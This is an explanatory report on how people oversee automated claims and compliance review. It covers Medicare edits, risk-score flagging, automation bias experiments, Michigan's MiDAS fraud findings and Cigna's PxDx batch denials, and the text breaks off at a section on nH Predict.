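# Human oversight of AI-assisted compliance and audit review

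## How automated review works and where people check it

Automated review uses software to check claims, filings or records against rules and pick out the ones a person should examine. Health insurers use it on bills from hospitals and doctors, tax agencies on returns, auditors on company ledgers, and regulators on the reports they receive. The tool may be a list of fixed rules, a statistical model or a generative AI system that reads documents. When it marks a case as possibly breaking a rule, that mark is called a flag.

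In many of these systems, a person must act before the tool's recommendation takes effect. Engineers and lawyers call this a human in the loop. That person, the reviewer, is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes, but their ability to do so depends on how many cases arrive per hour, what the screen shows, what happens to reviewers who disagree with the tool, and which cases never reach a person.

### The path of one claim

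Traditional Medicare is the US government's own health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The public can get a good view of how its claims are reviewed because the federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), publishes its instructions to the contractors that process and check claims.

Suppose a clinic bills Medicare for a vitamin B12 injection. It sends the claim electronically to a Medicare Administrative Contractor, a private company that handles Medicare claims. According to CMS's *Electronic Health Care Claims*, the contractor's software first tests whether the file meets the basic national standard for electronic claims and rejects the whole batch if it does not. A second round of tests rejects only the individual claims that contain errors. These tests check only format, so a claim that passes them can still be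 wrong.

The claim then goes through rule checks, which the trade calls edits. CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024) requires a contractor's system to be able to compare one procedure with another, the number of services with a period of time, a procedure with the place where it happened, and a diagnosis with a procedure. The manual's example of a diagnosis check is the B12 injection. Patients need it when they have pernicious anemia or have lost the stomach or the end of the small intestine, so the software looks for a diagnosis code that fits. An edit can pay or deny all or part of the claim, or suspend it until a clinician or claims analyst has read it.

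Before a contractor automates denials, CMS requires a "clear policy", meaning a statute, regulation or coverage determination that specifies when a service is always non-covered, incorrectly coded or improperly billed. Where such a policy exists, the contractor may deny the service without having a person review the claim, even if the clinic has attached documents. It may do the same for claims that exceed a set number of units for one patient on one day. Automated edits can also stop obvious typing errors, such as a claim for 10,000 blood cultures for one patient in a day.

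Many insurers use a risk score to find claims that break no hard rule but may still be unusual. A model compares each claim with past claims and scores how likely it is to be improper. The tool flags every claim above a threshold set by the insurer and passes the rest. CMS gives its contractors looser instructions. They may concentrate on services with high volume, high cost or a dramatic change in frequency, and CMS encourages them to use screening tools to find the claims most likely to contain improper billing. It also forbids them to deny payment simply because a claim fails a single screening criterion. A reviewer must examine the claim and make an individual determination.

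The flagged claim joins a queue, and the contractor can ask the clinic for the medical record. If the record arrives within 45 days and the contractor has not yet paid the claim, it generally has 30 calendar days to reach and document a decision. That deadline limits how long the claim waits, but how long someone spends reading it depends on staffing.

Human review of a claim can be deep or shallow. In what CMS calls medical record review, a nurse, therapist or physician uses notes, test results and medications to trace the patient's condition over time, then compares it with the policy's requirements. In a non-medical-record review, a person looks only at the information on the claim. CMS also tells most of its review contractors to check the accuracy of their clinicians' decisions, partly by measuring how much different reviewers agree.

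The reviewer approves or denies the claim, and the patient or clinic can appeal a denial. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, reports that people appeal only a small fraction of denials. It also cites evidence that nearly 82% of appealed prior authorization denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover its members. Prior authorization is an insurer's agreement, sought before treatment, to pay for a service. The 82% figure is strong evidence that many of the appealed denials were wrong or poorly documented, but weaker evidence about the other denials, since people probably appeal the cases they expect to win.

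The last stage is audit, when contractors can reopen a paid claim and revise the decision. A separate Medicare programme, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing, selects claims at random, so it can also reach claims that no tool flagged.

### What a standard check gains and what it loses

A fixed test treats every claim the same way, regardless of when it is reviewed. It takes a fraction of a second and can record which rule stopped which claim and when. Human reviewers cannot do any of this reliably. Two nurses can read the same policy differently, which is why CMS has its contractors measure agreement between reviewers.

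The same consistency also spreads errors. If a policy covers twelve therapy visits a year but a programmer enters the limit as two, the software denies every patient's claims from the third visit on, in every clinic, until somebody notices. A nurse who misread the policy would get only her own cases wrong. Because the software's denials are consistent, a supervisor who checks for consistency will see no problem. Once the insurer knows the rule was wrong, it can use the record to find every claim the rule affected, which is hard to do with one nurse's misreading.

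### Three kinds of tool, and what a reviewer can inspect

When automated review uses fixed rules, anyone who knows the policy can repeat the test by hand, comparing a value in the claim with the rule. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes rule-based systems and decision trees as interpretable by design and notes that many scholars prefer them for high-stakes decisions. However, fixed rules miss improper claims that no rule describes.

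A statistical risk score is harder to check. The model has learned from past cases which combinations of features went with improper claims, and the reviewer sees only its score and the input data. Some systems also explain the score with a method such as SHAP or LIME, which estimates how much each feature raised or lowered it. This may show that the clinic's billing volume raised the score, but not whether this patient needed this service. Mello and colleagues also describe how a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions learns from old denials as if they were correct and can reproduce them. A reviewer can't detect this problem by examining a single case.

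Generative AI is used for the parts of a review that require reading. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in a medical record of perhaps hundreds of pages and writes a summary, or answers whether the record meets the policy's criteria. The output is plain prose and the source documents are available, so a reviewer can check a sentence in the summary by looking for its source in the record. This can catch a hallucination, which is a statement the model has made up. Omissions are much harder to catch. To discover that the summary left out a failed earlier treatment, the reviewer has to read the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. To address this, Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary of the file.

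Insurers can use all three in sequence, with rules at intake, a score for sorting and a language model for the documents. It is unclear how common each is. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large US health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, in which 44% reported using AI to adjudicate claims and 37% for prior authorization. They add that there is little concrete evidence of how widely or how effectively insurers use AI for these purposes.

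### Ten thousand claims

In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 claims, 500 of them improper. Its tool flags 80% of the improper claims and 10% of the proper ones.

| | Improper claims | Proper claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the claim | 400 | 950 (false positives) | 1,350 |
| Tool passes the claim | 100 (false negatives) | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

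A false positive is a proper case that the tool flags, and a false negative is an improper case that it passes. Improper payments are not necessarily fraudulent. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, defines them as payments that do not conform to Medicare's policies or that lack the information needed to tell whether they do. The 5% in the example is roughly realistic, since Fierce Healthcare reports an official estimate of 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, for traditional Medicare in fiscal 2025. That estimate is a share of dollars, though, while the example counts claims.

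The tool catches 80% of the bad claims and wrongly flags only 10% of the good ones, yet only 400 of its 1,350 flags, about 30%, are correct. Good claims outnumber bad ones nineteen to one, so 10% of the good claims is more than 80% of the bad ones.

Reviewing all 1,350 flags at ten minutes each would take 225 hours, but the insurer's reviewers have only 45 hours, or two minutes per flag. Suppose that in two minutes they recognise and release half of the false positives. The other 475 valid claims are denied. If the reviewers also uphold all 400 correct flags, more than half of the insurer's 875 denials are wrong. Appeals would correct few of these errors. If one in ten of the 475 claimants appealed and every appeal succeeded, about 430 wrong denials would still stand.

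The insurer could raise the threshold. Suppose the tool then catches 60% of improper claims and wrongly flags 4% of proper ones. It flags 680 claims, which take 113 hours to read, half as long as before, but it passes 200 improper claims instead of 100. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. False positives burden the patient or clinic, while false negatives cost the insurer money and don't prompt complaints.

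### Four gaps in oversight

Too little time is the easiest gap to see because it can be calculated. A reviewer can check a date or a code in two minutes but can't assemble a clinical picture from a long record in that time. Even the ten-minute average may be optimistic. Healthcare Economist (2026), a health policy blog, describes AI as helping most with the simplest prior authorization cases, while complex ones still need people. When a tool removes the easy cases, the remaining ones take longer on average, and a staffing plan based on the old average will fall short. The remedies in EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) include a maximum workload per shift and a rule that operators do no other tasks while they supervise.

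Even a reviewer with plenty of time cannot check a flag if the screen shows only the flag and a score, without the record or the reason. A misleading summary may be worse than none because, as Mello and colleagues warn, it can give the reviewer a preconceived notion of the right answer. Reviewers also need to know how often the tool's flags are correct, which overall accuracy does not show. The tool in the example handles 8,950 of 10,000 claims correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 90%. A reviewer could wrongly take that to mean that nine in ten flags are right, when seven in ten are mistaken.

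A reviewer may also see the error and let it stand because they lack the authority or incentive to disagree. Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the formal power to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare recipients' declared income with tax data, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued. Many processed the notices without proper review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the tool should not harm a reviewer's career under a throughput metric, a requirement that fits insurance claims review. A claims reviewer with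 two minutes per claim also has a reason to agree with the tool, regardless of the patient's case, if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification.

The remaining gap is that nobody examines the cases the tool passed. In the example, 100 improper claims are among the 8,650 that no person reads. Skipping these claims makes sense day to day, because a reviewer who spends the full ten minutes on each claim finds an improper one about every 34 minutes among the flagged claims, compared with one in more than 14 hours among the passed claims. But unless someone reads some of the passed claims, the insurer cannot know that its tool catches 80% of improper claims. That percentage depends on the number missed, which is stipulated in the example but which a real insurer has to estimate. EDPS recommends sampling decision logs with both positive and negative outcomes and offers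 10% as an example of a rate. Here that would mean reading 1,000 claims, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes each, nearly four times what the insurer has. A smaller random sample would fit the available time but give a rougher estimate. Reading 270 passed claims would take all 45 hours and find about three improper ones.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the means to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Time, information and authority all affect whether a reviewer meets that standard. Unlike the other gaps, this last one would remain even if the reviewer fully met the standard, because the 100 claims never reach the flagged queue.

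### Automation bias and the signature

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a tool's output without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into two types. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output, as when a reviewer denies a valid claim because the tool flagged it. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the tool gave no warning. An insurer that never reviews the claims its tool passes has, in effect, built omission errors into its procedure.

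*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the tool anyway. Putting the medical record on the same screen as the flag might help a reviewer who would otherwise not look at it, but it does little for one who has read the record and still defers to the tool, perhaps because of the incentives above. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of the research, Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude that explanations often fail to reduce the bias and that getting people to put effort into verification works better.

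People may also discount advice because it comes from a tool, a tendency called algorithm aversion. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that blind acceptance and rejection on principle can both make the combined result worse than the tool's own. In the example, a reviewer who released every flagged claim would wrongly deny none but would pay all 500 improper claims.

Some of the 475 wrong denials may come from automation bias, and others from two minutes being too short for anyone, with or without a tool. Time pressure could also increase automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, cites studies in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and others in which they relied on it less.

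A careful review and a cursory one can look the same from outside. The reviewers in the example sign 1,350 decisions whether they spend ten minutes on each or two. Financial auditors faced this problem well before the current AI tools. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the US regulator of public-company auditors, warns that a sign-off on a management review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. It directs auditors to examine who performed the review and with what competence and authority, what information that person used, what size of discrepancy triggered an investigation, and how the person resolved it. Data protection authorities reason similarly. Under EU guidelines quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the tool's output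 without any actual influence on the result.

Counting how often reviewers disagree with a tool is a better check on oversight than counting their signatures, but not by as much as it seems. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. A high rate of disagreement is no more reliable as a sign of good oversight. The reviewers in the example override 35% of flags (475 of 1,350), which would look like vigorous oversight in an annual report, but they should have overridden 70%.

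Telling these situations apart requires knowing the right answer to some of the cases in advance. EDPS suggests planting known anomalies in the work and measuring how accurately and how fast operators respond, provided that the test does not affect real people. The insurer could add 50 flagged claims that it already knows are proper to the queue, without letting the reviewers' decisions affect any payment. If the reviewers deny 25 of them, the insurer can estimate that its reviewers uphold about half of wrong flags, without waiting for patients to appeal.

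## Studies of whether reviewers catch a tool's errors

The most informative experiments on oversight resemble the insurer's test with 50 planted claims. The researcher knows the right answer to each case, randomly assigns people different tools and counts the errors they let through. Few experiments do all of this. The participants in those below were recruiters, bankers, auditors, police officers and civil servants, not insurance reviewers, so the results apply to claims review only as far as the tasks resemble it.

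### Recruiters with a better and a worse tool

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen job applicants. Each read 44 applications and chose whom to call for an interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from data on people whose mathematics had been tested in an OECD survey, so he could score every decision.

He assigned the recruiters at random to work with no tool, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85%, or one that was almost never wrong. The instructions stated the tool's accuracy. The first twelve applications were practice, eight of them with the tool's advice, and recruiters learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. Only the last 32 counted. Accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 on top of an hourly wage that averaged about $40.

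Dell’Acqua expected the better tool to make people careless, and he wrote a small model to explain why. The tool gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and poor ones low, and a number *a* (1 or more) sets how sharply the scores separate them. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, a recruiter who sees the score should believe that this candidate is good with probability

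P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

Reading the application properly takes the recruiter some effort, *C*, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. In the model, a proper reading always reveals the truth. The recruiter therefore reads properly only when *P* is between *C* and 1−*C*, where the tool leaves real doubt, and otherwise follows the tool.

A better tool makes fewer mistakes but also leaves the recruiter with less doubt, so they read fewer applications. Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. With a tool that would be right 75% of the time on its own (*a* = 2), the recruiter reads 80% of the applications, and 1% of the final decisions are wrong. With a tool that is right 87.5% of the time (*a* = 3), the recruiter reads 41%, and errors rise to about 1.6%. With one that is right 97% of the time (*a* = 5), the recruiter reads about 10%, and errors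 fall to 0.7%. The middle tool gives the worst results because it is accurate enough to discourage checking but still makes a fair number of mistakes.

The weak point is the assumption that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, since the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without a tool. The table below adds Dell'Acqua's estimate of each tool's effect to the average for the group without a tool.

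| Tool | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Right over 99% of the time | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent one and a half times as long on each application as those with no tool. Those with the 85% tool spent about a second and a half less than the no-tool group, a difference well within the margin of error. So there is good evidence that a visibly flawed tool made people slow down, but little evidence that a good one made them read less than they would have without it.

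The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The one-point gap between the two imperfect tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua relies on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale. On that measure, the weaker tool added 0.29 points and the better one 0.08, a borderline difference (p = 0.06). A popular retelling in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, goes further and has recruiters with the high-quality tool deciding worse than recruiters with none. In the study's estimates, they did about two points better, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

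Comparing the recruiters with the tool alone is more useful for anyone designing a review. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% tool would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. Dell'Acqua does not report how many of the tool's mistakes they caught, but his averages allow a rough estimate. Out of 100 applications, the tool got 15 wrong and the recruiters overruled it on 26. To reach just under 75 correct decisions, they must have fixed about 8 of the tool's mistakes and changed about 18 correct recommendations to wrong ones. By this estimate, they missed nearly half of the tool's errors, and most of their overrides were wrong.

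The same calculation for the tool that was 75% accurate implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes but wrongly rejected about 23 correct recommendations. That catch rate is implausibly high for people who are right 72% of the time unaided, so these figures are only a rough indication. They depend on rounded accuracy figures and on estimates that Dell'Acqua adjusted for recruiters' backgrounds.

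Experienced recruiters seemed to second-guess the tools more. The near-perfect tool raised their accuracy by 11 points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters. The 75%-accurate tool raised it by 3 points, compared with almost nothing for the less experienced. The margins of error are too wide to be confident in either difference.

The task is much more like a quick check of a claim form than reading a medical record, with a short file, a yes-or-no decision and about 20 seconds to make it. The recruiters also had advantages that a claims reviewer may lack, including a bonus for accuracy and an accurate figure for how often the tool was right. A tool's overall accuracy can be high even when most of its flags are wrong, so reviewers who know only that figure could check the flags far less carefully than they should.

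### Auditors who discount a tool's evidence

In auditing, the clearest evidence is of algorithm aversion. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a complex estimate (a figure that a company's managers work out from assumptions, such as expected loan losses). Auditors who received the evidence from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections to management's figure than those who received it from a human specialist. The difference was greatest when management had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs.

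This experiment is the closest to compliance review because a professional compares what an organisation has declared with independent evidence, then decides whether to demand a change. An auditor who discounts a tool's correct evidence lets a misstatement stand, with the same result as if the tool had missed it. The source of the evidence changed the auditors' judgment, but the experiment does not establish which group made the better adjustment. Some of the gap between the groups could come from trusting human specialists too much.

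Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself. If so, one rushed reviewer could discount a tool's advice and another could accept it because each is relying on a general opinion about software.

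*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, describes professionals' reluctance to use algorithms as highly dependent on context, and distinguishes decisions about running a business from decisions about what to report to outsiders. Gies College of Business (2025) summarises a newer study by Ulla and Commerford in which the way a firm described its AI's ability to adapt influenced how far people relied on it. An insurer could therefore change its reviewers' behaviour by describing the same tool differently in training.

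### Bankers and HR staff with a discriminatory tool

Random mistakes may partly cancel out over many cases, but a tool biased against one group keeps harming that group. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human overseers would prevent this harm. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. A longer report on the project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, followed in 2025.

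The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The professionals later saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

A third of the professionals decided without a tool. Another third used what the researchers called a generic tool, which included gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest used a "fair" tool built without those two inputs. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

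The professionals hardly followed either tool. Even when the tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the tool, but the groups with a tool earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias.

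The generic tool, which was discriminatory, still changed which applicants were successful. On their own, the professionals favoured women. With the fair tool they favoured neither sex, while the generic tool led them to favour men and discriminate against Italian applicants. A small influence was enough because it pushed every decision in the same direction. Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one.

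It is less clear how the professionals' own prejudices affected their use of the tools. In Gaudeul and colleagues' regressions, a participant's stated preferences had about the same influence with either tool as with none. This suggests that people brought their preferences to the task and neither tool removed them. Gaudeul and colleagues go further than the regressions support. They conclude that participants overrode the fair tool to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with them.

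A nurse reviewing claims can compare each one with a written policy, but these professionals were given no standard for deciding that a recommendation was wrong. In follow-up interviews, thirteen of them described problems that claims reviewers would recognise. They wanted to know whether their past decisions had been correct and when to override the tool. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

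### Advice that fits what people already think

Selective adherence means following a tool mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or stereotypes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it and for automation bias in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert.

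In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not reproduce this selective adherence. The researchers suggested that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. That explanation is plausible but untested.

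In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This gives some protection against a faulty tool, because an officer with sound instincts will resist bad advice, but it doesn't help when the officer's instincts are wrong. In claims review, a nurse who suspects a clinic of overbilling may accept every flag against it, including the false ones, and give a trusted hospital the benefit of the doubt.

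People can also adopt a tool's bias when they have little other information. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names and affiliations signalled their race. After one round without advice, participants saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices came to mirror the bias. When candidates are equally qualified, a careful reviewer could not identify any single choice as an error, because the bias appears only in the totals, which an individual reviewer does not see.

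The researchers in Washington simulated the AI suggestions so that they could control the level of bias. None of these experiments had people check a language model's summary against a long record, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would notice that a summary left out a failed treatment.

The same group of people can show both over-reliance and aversion. Dell'Acqua's recruiters accepted many of the 85% tool's mistakes and rejected even more of its good advice, because they had no way to tell the two apart. People follow a tool more when it has a reputation for accuracy or when they already agree with its advice. They resist advice that contradicts their own view, and auditors sometimes resist advice simply because it comes from a machine. Reviewers can react in any of these ways without finding out whether the recommendation is correct in the case at hand.

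### What has been tried

Explanations are the most common proposal for helping reviewers catch errors, but the results are discouraging. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust in the system. Gaudeul and colleagues gave all users of a tool an explanation of how each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Users of the generic tool could see that it had marked women down, but this did not stop it from shifting their choices towards men. The shift might have been even larger without explanations, since no group used a tool without them.

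Training with feedback has had more mixed results. After their practice rounds, Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the better tools more often, so they understood roughly how reliable each one was. But they had also read each tool's accuracy in the instructions, and every group practised, so the experiment does not show what effect the training had. Knowing a tool's average accuracy did not make the recruiters good at finding its mistakes. To teach that, practice would probably have to concentrate on the kinds of case the tool gets wrong, which an insurer would first have to identify.

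Holding people accountable for the result may help, depending on what they are accountable for. The recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet those with the 85% tool still did worse than the tool alone. The bankers and HR staff also had money at stake and turned down advice that would have earned them more. Neither experiment can show how people would have behaved without the incentive, because everyone in each one worked under the same payment rule. The interviews in the European study suggest a different risk, since participants put their company's interests first when those conflicted with fairness. A claims reviewer who answers to a manager for cost or speed could well become less willing to overrule a denial.

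Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the tool's. None of these experiments compared that arrangement with the usual one. It should stop the tool from shaping the reviewer's first impression, and it would let a supervisor see when the advice changed someone's mind. But the police experiment suggests that a reviewer who has already reached the wrong conclusion may feel confirmed when the tool agrees. The method also requires reviewers to assess every case independently, which the insurer's reviewers could not do in two minutes.

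Planted errors, which EDPS recommends for testing operators, mainly measure oversight. They could also train reviewers if the reviewers learned afterwards which errors they had missed, as the recruiters did in their practice rounds. The studies here do not compare people who expect planted errors with people who do not, so it remains unclear whether the expectation itself keeps reviewers attentive.

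Dell'Acqua proposes designing tools to keep their users engaged, even if that makes the tools less accurate. Judging by his own figures, this would be a poor choice for an insurer. Recruiters spent ten seconds longer on each application with the 75% tool than with the 85% tool, with no clear gain in correct decisions. An insurer would do better to keep the 85% tool and have reviewers spend the extra ten seconds on the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

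*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, makes proposals that concern the organisation more than the individual. It calls for clear guidelines on overriding a tool, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Monitoring outcomes would at least address the problem in the Washington experiment, where the bias could not be seen in any single decision. The researchers developed these proposals from the experiment, interviews and workshops, and have not yet tested them.

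### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan provided a real-world comparison between decisions made with and without a person, in a program that greatly harmed the people involved. From 2013 to 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. If a claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any staff member examining the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

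Staff had some involvement in other fraud findings. When the state later reviewed its cases, it overturned most of the fully automated findings and a smaller but still large share of those involving staff. One would expect this gap if staff caught some of the software's errors, but the reversals of findings that involved staff suggest that they missed or accepted many others.

The comparison between staff and software doesn't isolate what the staff contributed, because nobody assigned the cases at random. For example, nine in ten accusations might be false when the claimant had not replied, and only half when the claimant had. If staff handled only the cases with a reply and approved every accusation, their findings would still look much more accurate than the software's, but the difference would come entirely from the claimants' replies. Staff might instead have received the harder cases,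 and then the comparison would understate their contribution.

"Some human involvement" is also a loose description that could cover both an investigator who telephoned the employer and a clerk who completed one step on a screen. A reversal means that the finding of fraud did not stand, but the state may still have overpaid the claimant because of an honest mistake. For a fair test, the agency would have had to randomly assign similar cases to the software alone or to a person with a defined task, then have someone judge the results without knowing how each case was handled.

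The agency stopped letting the software issue fraud findings by itself in 2015 and later refunded money it had wrongly collected. Claimants also sued, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed later that year to settle for $20 million.

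## Claim denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud without anyone examining their cases. Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest US health insurers, kept a doctor formally in charge of medical denials, but both now face lawsuits alleging that software made the decisions. Cigna's tool compares billing codes after treatment, while UnitedHealth's predicts how long a patient will need care.

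### Cigna's list of diagnoses

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it said the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that the medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

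The tool behind the denial was PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is among those accepted for the procedure. It can approve a match automatically, but it sends a mismatch to a medical director as a denial to sign. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 took about ten seconds.

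PxDx's matching is much like the diagnosis check that Medicare's contractors run on B12 injections. But Cigna used PxDx to deny claims on medical grounds, and many states require a company doctor to review a claim before it is denied for that reason. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that some at Cigna had worried about a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved the system.

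Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the work at Cigna, gave a financial reason for the design. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a doctor reviews it, and former executives said that this can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny them this way. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it went on to do. Staff estimated that the addition would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if nobody read the files.

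Muney defended PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna already had the right to deny, including some for unneeded or harmful care. That defence holds only if the list is right for each patient, and the doctors who signed the denials had no patient record to check it against. Two of them complained that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

A doctor who opens the file can still make a bad decision. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

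Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx sorts claims by diagnosis code to pay for certain routine screenings faster. It also said the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment, although a patient can still be left with the bill. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain what the examination involved.

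### What 1.2 seconds measures

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a follow-up article, ProPublica attributed these figures to internal spreadsheets. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard, also a spreadsheet, showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The original article does not explain how the average was calculated.

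At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 150 doctors full time for the two months. A few claims could have received careful reviews, but not many, because spending ten minutes on just 600 claims, one in 500, would have used up the 100 hours.

The often-repeated figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is uncertain. ProPublica's web page had a counter showing how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader was on the page. A copy of the article published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025) shows the counter at 6,618 claims after just under 92 minutes. That is 1.2 claims per second, or about 0.8 seconds per claim, so either the counter or the article's text inverts the rate. Both times are too short to read a medical record, but neither shows how many of the denials were wrong. It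 is also unclear what share of PxDx claims Cigna paid.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

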